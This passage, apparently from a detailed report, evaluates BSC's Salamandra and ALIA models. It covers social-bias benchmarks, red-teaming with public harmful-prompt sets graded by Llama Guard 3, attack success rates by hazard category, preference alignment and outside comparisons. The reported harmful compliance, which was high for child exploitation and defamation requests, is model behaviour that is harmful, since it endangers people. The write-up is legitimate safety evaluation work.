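To test for social bias, BSC used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), an English dataset by US researchers. Each item describes a short situation with two people, only one of whom belongs to a stereotyped group. In one item, a man and a woman both get hard mathematics questions in a job interview, and the model is asked who is bad at mathematics. In the ambiguous version, the right answer is "unknown". The clear version adds a sentence that reveals the answer, which fits the stereotype in half the cases and contradicts it in the rest.

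For ambiguous questions, the difference score is

Diffₐ = (n_ab − n_ac) / nₐ

Here nₐ is the number of ambiguous questions, n_ab the number of answers that follow the stereotype, and n_ac the number that go against it. The score is 0 if the model always answers "unknown" or if its wrong answers split evenly, so it is only meaningful together with accuracy. For clear questions, BSC took the accuracy on items that fit the stereotype and subtracted the accuracy on items that contradict it.

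The table includes EsBBQ, BSC's version for Spain, which was still preliminary when BSC ran these tests.

| Model | English: clear, correct | English: ambiguous, correct | English: Diffₐ | Spanish: clear, correct | Spanish: ambiguous, correct | Spanish: Diffₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 54% | 3% | 0.02 | 50% | 18% | 0.01 |
| 2B tuned | 67% | 2% | 0.04 | 64% | 5% | 0.03 |
| 7B base | 79% | 3% | 0.08 | 72% | 10% | 0.06 |
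| 7B tuned | 92% | 4% | 0.15 | 88% | 7% | 0.22 |

The tuned 7B almost always found the answer when the text contained it. When the text didn't, the model almost always named one of the two people anyway, doing so in 96% of ambiguous cases in English. The difference score of 0.15 means that about 55.5% of all its answers in these cases followed the stereotype and 40.5% went against it. In Spanish, the split was 57.5% to 35.5%. The effect mostly disappeared when the text contained the answer, with difference scores of only 0.02 in English and 0.04 in Spanish.

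The finished Spanish test and a parallel Catalan one appeared in July 2025 in *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues, 2025). To replace stereotypes specific to the United States, the team surveyed people in Spain and collected 705 responses containing 289 distinct stereotypes. They checked the 234 original question templates against the survey and published sources, then dropped 21, changed the target group in 68 and kept 145 with the same groups. They also wrote 110 new templates, including some about regions of Spain, for a total of 323, which generate 27,320 questions in each language.

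Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues, most of whom work at BSC, found that the tuned Salamandra 7B was more accurate on clear questions than any other model they tested, including larger ones. It also had the highest bias score on ambiguous questions. They suggest that it may have absorbed Spanish stereotypes from its training text, and ask whether a model can learn about a society without learning its prejudices. Their data are not enough to tell, because models that understand the questions poorly also get low bias scores. In the preliminary Spanish test, for example, the base 2B had a bias score of 0.01 but answered only 50% of the clear questions correctly.

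The scoring method may also contribute to the low accuracy on ambiguous questions. The prompt contains only the situation and the question. The software computes how likely the model is to continue with each of 11 possible answers, nine of which are ways of saying "unknown", and selects the most likely one. Because the prompt doesn't list "unknown" as an option, naming someone from the text is the natural continuation. Still, the larger tuned Qwen2.5 models did better on ambiguous questions than on clear ones under the same conditions, so a model can learn not to guess, though Salamandra evidently didn't learn this from its tuning.

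BSC also checked whether the base models wrote more negatively about minorities, using prompts about gender, sexual orientation and race in English, Spanish and Catalan. It found a statistically significant difference only for the 2B model in English.

### Testing with harmful requests

Red-teaming means attacking a model with requests designed to produce harmful answers. BSC sampled 500 prompts from each of three public collections: M-AdvBench, the red-teaming part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and the Aya red-teaming set. The instruction-tuned 7B model answered each prompt three times, because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, assigned each prompt to a hazard category or labeled it safe, and then classified the whole exchange as safe or unsafe. BSC counted an attack as successful if the exchange was classified as unsafe.

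The 7B was most vulnerable to requests involving child sexual exploitation and defamation, where attack success rates reached 86%. Rates were between 40% and 60% for violent crime, non-violent crime, suicide and self-harm, and sexual content. They were below 40% for weapons of mass harm, hate, and prompts the classifier had labeled safe. BSC left out categories with fewer than 30 prompts. Attacks succeeded about as often in Spanish as in English, or less often.

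BSC ran the English and Spanish tests on Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model of similar size that also lacked preference alignment. Aya was generally more resistant to attacks than Salamandra, though its lead was smaller in Spanish. The missing alignment step therefore can't fully explain Salamandra's results. BSC writes that tuning made its models less likely than the base models to produce harmful content and more resistant to attacks, but its red-teaming results cover only the tuned 7B.

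The percentages are rough. No people graded the answers, for lack of time and money. BSC produced all the Catalan prompts by machine translation, and its Spanish-speaking staff found grammatical errors in the human-written Spanish prompts from Aya. Llama Guard 3 had no training in moderating Catalan. In two of the collections, it labeled 40% to 60% of the prompts safe, including several that BSC considered plainly harmful. Similar mistakes in grading the answers would make the model look safer than it is, especially in Catalan. The classifier also marked some violent fiction as unsafe, which has the opposite effect. Each test stopped after one answer, although longer conversations make harmful answers more likely.

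BSC has since worked on the grading problem by building *Salamandra-7b-instruct-guard* (2025), a safety classifier for Catalan, Spanish and English based on the tuned 7B. Its training data includes about 5,000 Catalan and Spanish samples, each labeled by three people. On a 722-sample test, it scored 0.797 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while Llama Guard 3 scored 0.717. It still got about one label in five wrong. The annotators often disagreed with one another, so part of the uncertainty comes from the definition of "unsafe" rather than from the classifier.

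The 7B has also changed considerably. The 2026 version that FriendliAI hosts was trained on 714,000 conversations and then preference-aligned on about 70,000 pairs of answers. About 18,000 of these pairs concern safety, most of them in Spanish or Catalan. BSC reports an average attack success rate of 4.5% across five languages on prompts its own annotators wrote. Alignment probably made the model much safer, but this rate isn't comparable with the earlier ones because both the prompts and the grader are new. The grader, DeepSeek-V3, also wrote many of the training conversations and rated the answers for the preference pairs, so BSC tested the model partly against the standards of a system that helped train it.

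## The 40B model and the family's reception outside BSC

BSC built the 40B model for uses where quality matters more than cost. *Salamandra Technical Report* estimated that training would take 215 days on 512 to 2,048 chips. The run was unstable at first, so BSC tightened its gradient clipping, which limits how much one batch of text can change the parameters.

Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, launched the model in January 2025 under a name taken from ALIA, the country's AI initiative. A month later, the technical report still described the model as in training. Unless the report was out of date, Sánchez launched an unfinished model and BSC later replaced the weights, as it did with the 7B.

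### 9.37 trillion tokens and 48 layers

BSC's *ALIA-40b Model Card* gives 9.37 trillion training tokens for the base model. BSC stopped the first corpus partway through its second pass, then switched to the version with FineWeb-Edu. It finished with 160 billion tokens of higher-quality text and 6.3 billion for lengthening the context window:

1.6 × 2.4 + 2 × 2.68 + 0.160 + 0.0063 = 9.366 trillion

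The 7B trained on 12.9 trillion tokens, so the largest model, the 40B, trained on the least text. The 40B went through the same Basque text about seven times in the main passes, compared with ten for the 7B. Training the 40B still took almost four times as much computation as training the 7B, estimated roughly by multiplying parameters by tokens.

The documents disagree about the model's depth. The technical report lists 40 layers and the card 48, but both give exactly 40,433,885,184 parameters, which is enough to settle the matter. Each token's representation has 8,192 numbers. The 64 attention heads share eight records of earlier tokens, which together hold 1,024 numbers of each kind (keys and values) per token. The feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately, has three tables and an inner width of 24,576. One layer therefore contains:

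- Attention: 2 × 8,192² + 2 × 8,192 × 1,024 = 150,994,944
- Feed-forward: 3 × 8,192 × 24,576 = 603,979,776
- Normalization: 2 × 8,192 = 16,384

Each layer has 754,991,104 parameters. The two embedding tables add 4,194,304,000, and a final normalization step adds 8,192. The total matches the published figure exactly with 48 layers but would be only 34.4 billion with 40, so the 40 layers given in the technical report is a mistake.

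The vocabulary takes up nearly half of the 2B model's parameters but only a tenth of the 40B's. At two bytes per parameter, the 40B's weights alone fill 81 gigabytes, so running it takes more than one of MareNostrum 5's 64-gigabyte chips.

### Strong in Basque, less so in Spanish

The table compares the 40B's scores from its model card with the technical report's scores for the 7B and Gemma-2 9B. All three are base models and were given five solved examples in the prompt.

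| Test | Salamandra 7B | ALIA-40b | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque proficiency | 39.7 | 60.4 | 40.5 |
| Stories, Basque | 66.1 | 72.2 | 62.4 |
| Stories, Catalan | 75.5 | 80.0 | 75.5 |
| Stories, Spanish | 74.3 | 79.5 | 76.9 |
| Stories, English | 79.1 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| XQuAD, Spanish | 72.3 | 73.4 | 77.8 |
| Translation, Basque | 17.0 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| Translation, Catalan | 30.6 | 33.7 | 30.8 |
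| Translation, Spanish | 23.4 | 25.9 | 24.6 |

The gain in Basque is large. The unfinished checkpoint in the technical report had already scored 54.3 on the proficiency test, and the later model scored six points higher. The 40B scored 61.1 on the Basque reading test, where the 7B had scored only 33.5.

Gemma-2 9B did better than the 40B checkpoint at reading Spanish, despite being less than a quarter of its size. Gemma scored 87.6 on the Spanish version of Belebele, and the checkpoint scored 74.9. On XQuAD, the 40B beat the 7B by only 1.1 points, which is within the variation of about 1.5% that BSC attributes to software differences. The model card has no scores for rival models, and none for Belebele or mathematics, although those were the 7B's weakest areas.

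BSC also lengthened the context window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. The model represents a token's position as an angle of rotation. BSC rescaled these angles, using a method from Llama 3.1, so that distant positions would resemble ones the model had already been trained on. To test the result, BSC hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park inside a long text and gave the model the sentence's opening words. Passing this test only requires the model to find and copy the rest of the sentence, so it doesn't show that the model can follow a long argument or combine facts from different pages.

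Like the smaller models, the 40B did very poorly on bias questions whose right answer was "unknown".

### The instruction-tuned versions

By January 2026 BSC had published ALIA-40b-instruct, warning in that version's card that the model had "not yet undergone a full alignment procedure to ensure safety". Later versions have names that seem to give the year and month. On Hugging Face, where the unit publishes as BSC-LT, the card for *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606* describes it as the latest release and mentions an earlier 2605 version. It also refers users to a separate model, ALIA-40b-fc-2606, for calling outside software.

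The 2606 version builds on a base model with another 424 billion tokens of training. BSC then used 39 billion tokens to extend the context window to 163,840 tokens, five times that of the released base model. With a full window, the key-value cache takes about 32 gigabytes on top of the weights.

The tuning data grew from 272,869 conversations for the 2024 models to 713,619. Basque conversations increased from 1,622 to 59,359 and Galician ones from 702 to 56,724, which corrects the most obvious imbalance in the first set. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, produced most of the examples in both languages. For each language, it translated about 34,000 mathematics problems with solutions and wrote about 16,000 questions and answers from educational web pages. These examples may teach the model to reason in Basque, but they contain little everyday Basque.

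BSC now publishes the tuning sets, an improvement for a project meant to account for its data. However, DeepSeek has not published the training data for the model that generated many of the answers in those sets.

For preference alignment, earlier ALIA models wrote several answers to each prompt, and DeepSeek-V3 rated them. BSC turned the ratings into 70,114 pairs of a better and a worse answer, after using more than five times as many for the previous version. It trained on them with direct preference optimization, which minimizes this quantity for each pair:

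Loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

Here π(y⁺) and π(y⁻) are the probabilities the model gives to the better and worse answers, π₀ gives the same probabilities before alignment, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model favors the better answer more than it did before alignment. β, which BSC set to 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

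BSC's evaluation of the result is hard to use. Human graders gave the model 86 out of 100 for following instructions, but they graded only 20 tasks. A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gave it 69 on a larger set. On 200 tasks that required data in a particular format, an automatic benchmark gave the model 62% for JSON and 26% for XML, while the judge model gave it 18% and 4% on the same tasks. The XML scores are consistent with 12 and 2 successes out of 47. Even at the higher score, a developer who needs valid XML could not rely on the model. BSC-LT lists no scores for other models, so the table doesn't show how ALIA compares with its rivals.

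BSC reports the same average attack success rate, 4.5% across five languages, for the 40B and the 2026 version of the 7B. The two models could have tied despite their different sizes, or BSC may have copied the figure from one model card to the other. The average also doesn't show the results for child sexual exploitation and defamation, where the 2024 version of the 7B was weakest. The new alignment data has 1,263 and 1,413 pairs on these subjects, each about half the 2,838 on weapons. For Basque, the numbers are 61 and 73. Without a rate for each category and language, a user can't tell whether BSC has fixed the worst weaknesses.

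### Translation models

BSC has had more success adapting Salamandra to a single task it was already good at. *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA* describes SalamandraTA, a family of 2B and 7B models for translation between 38 European languages. The team first continued pre-training on 6.57 billion pairs of matching sentences, then tuned the models on translation instructions. The pairs cover 172 of the 1,406 possible translation directions, centered on English, Spanish and Catalan. For the rest, the models have to combine what they learned from the directions they were trained on.

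For the 2025 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT25), BSC trained the 7B model on a second corpus. It tested the result on translation from English into languages including Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, none of which was in Salamandra's original training data.

The first translation corpus contained 424 billion tokens, the same number that BSC later added to the 40B. BSC describes the 40B's extra data only as high-quality, but the match suggests that BSC reused the translation corpus. If so, the new 40B should translate better than its base model, but the published evaluation of the 2606 version includes no translation scores that could confirm this.

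### Tests by other researchers

ALIA's worst outside result came early, when Rhomrasi, Ahsini and colleagues (2025) tested it for *LLM performance on mathematical reasoning in Catalan language*. They used problems from the Kangaroo, a school mathematics competition. Each problem has five possible answers, so guessing gets 20% right on average. According to Conejero, a member of the team, ALIA scored below this and came last among the models tested, while DeepSeek's models scored as high as 96%. ALIA also often failed to give complete reasoning.

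The study appeared in March 2025, when the 40B existed only as a base model. A model without instruction tuning may not answer a question or explain its answer, and a missing answer presumably counted as wrong. The 40B's below-chance score therefore probably reflects how it responded as well as its knowledge. The result was still a fair warning to anyone who thought the January launch had given Spain a finished assistant. More than a third of the conversations in the tuned 2606 version's training data are about mathematics, but BSC's model card still says that it may fail at complex logical puzzles.

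Conejero concludes that Europe should distill large models into smaller, specialized ones by training the small models on the large models' output. BSC has since moved partly in that direction by using DeepSeek-V3 to write its tuning data.

The most detailed outside comparison is in Portugal's *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a 9B model for European Portuguese and compares it with twelve other tuned models, including Salamandra 7B. The table shows some of the results. Higher scores are better except in the last two rows, which give the percentage of harmful requests that produced an unsafe or controversial answer.

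| Test in Portuguese | Salamandra 7B | EuroLLM 9B | Apertus 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social common sense | 44.8 | 40.8 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 41.0 |
| Physical common sense | 70.4 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 66.6 | 70.3 |
| Translation | 65.6 | 70.4 | 67.2 | 63.9 | 66.5 |
| Writing European rather than Brazilian Portuguese | 42.7 | 70.5 | 28.1 | 20.0 | 72.1 |
| School exams, written answers | 34.1 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 69.7 |
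| Mathematics | 18.7 | 52.5 | 48.8 | 74.0 | 73.1 |
| Following instructions | 24.2 | 49.4 | 58.6 | 61.6 | 47.7 |
| Simple Safety Tests | 18.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| XSTest | 23.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

The outside evaluation matches BSC's own results, showing good common sense, adequate translation and poor mathematics. It also measured how well the models follow instructions and write exam answers, which BSC had not tested directly, and Salamandra was the worst of all the models at both. That is a serious weakness in an assistant, and the small 2024 tuning set probably explains much of it.

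Portuguese is not one of the languages BSC promised to support in its tuned models, so the scores may understate how well Salamandra works in Spanish or Catalan. The Portuguese team also machine-translated several of the tests and had its own model to promote, but it had no obvious reason to treat Salamandra worse than EuroLLM, and it thanks BSC for computing time. The team cites the 2025 technical report for Salamandra, so it probably tested a version from before BSC's preference alignment.

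*AMALIA Technical Report* adds to the evidence that Salamandra's lack of an alignment step doesn't fully explain its safety results. Before preference alignment, the Portuguese model AMALIA gave bad answers to 3.4% of the Simple Safety Tests and 1.9% of XSTest, and alignment roughly halved those rates. Instruction tuning alone can evidently make a model much safer than Salamandra was, at least if the examples include suitable refusals.

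*ALBA* (2026) describes one of the Portuguese benchmarks separately. The benchmark has 800 questions written by language experts on subjects such as syntax, wordplay and culture, and a model grades the answers. Salamandra scored 27.4 out of 100, above OLMo 2 and Mistral but below EuroLLM (38.5) and Apertus (38.7). The same score appears in the AMALIA report, so the two count as one result.

Some model comparisons and overviews from outside BSC leave out Salamandra. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the new version of a Swiss open model, compares its 8B model with EuroLLM, OLMo 3 and Marin as fully open rivals in multilingual tests, but not with Salamandra. The omission is more surprising in Basque, the language where BSC's models did best against their rivals. In *Zein hizkuntza eredu da hobea euskaraz*, xezpeleta introduces an independent ranking of models for Basque and names Latxa and Kimu as the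 important ones made for the language, but does not mention Salamandra or ALIA.

HiTZ, BSC's partner in the ILENIA project, built its newest Latxa models by adapting Alibaba's Qwen3, a strong foreign model, to Basque, while BSC trains its own models from scratch. Adapting is cheaper, and the adapted models inherit skills that Salamandra lacks, such as mathematics. However, nobody outside Alibaba can inspect Qwen3's training data, and BSC set out to avoid relying on a model like that.

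### Reception in Catalonia

Catalan language organizations have praised BSC's work mainly for its data. In Ara's *Catalan on the internet*, Genís Roca, president of Accent Obert, a group that promotes Catalan online, credits the Aina project with increasing the Catalan training corpus a hundredfold. A Fundació Irla report on AI and smaller languages (2026) includes case studies of Aina and Iceland's work with OpenAI, and presents Aina as an example of acting early. Neither judgment depends on how good Salamandra is. Other developers can also use the larger corpus, and if they do, it may help Catalan speakers most through models that BSC did not make.

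Advice to people choosing a model has favored BSC's competitors. Softcatalà, a nonprofit that develops software and language tools in Catalan, tested 19 models in the language in 2026. Noguera Martínez (2026) reported the results for the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat in *Quina és la millor IA en català*, under a headline saying that neither GPT nor Claude had come first. The article also relayed a recommendation for a free model that people can run at home. For a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, Softcatalà's *Models d'intel·ligència artificial en català per a usar en local* recommends Qwen3.5 9B in compressed form, with Google's Gemma 3 4B as the alternative. Salamandra 7B would take up about 4 gigabytes at the same compression, so its size can't explain the preference for the others.

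Use of the 40B also looks modest. Hugging Face's monthly count shows 1,059 downloads for the 2606 version and 334 for the base model. These figures leave out compressed copies and use through hosting companies, but they are low for a model that a prime minister launched. The hardware is one obstacle, and BSC strongly advises against running the tuned version in Ollama, a popular program for local models, because compatibility problems can seriously degrade the answers.

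Softcatalà has since started a test that could correct some weaknesses of automatic scoring. Diari de la Llengua's *Intel·ligència artificial en català amb caliu humà* (2026) describes how volunteers on Softcatalà's ArenaCat site see two answers to a task without knowing which models wrote them. They choose the better one, declare a tie or reject both. The tasks include correcting, rephrasing, translating and writing text, and each volunteer must first pass a short Catalan test. Softcatalà plans to publish overall and per-task rankings. Human judges can notice unnatural phrasing borrowed from Spanish, or a mixture of dialects, which a multiple-choice benchmark would miss. Their votes could therefore show whether BSC's care in collecting Catalan text gave its models better Catalan than their general scores suggest.
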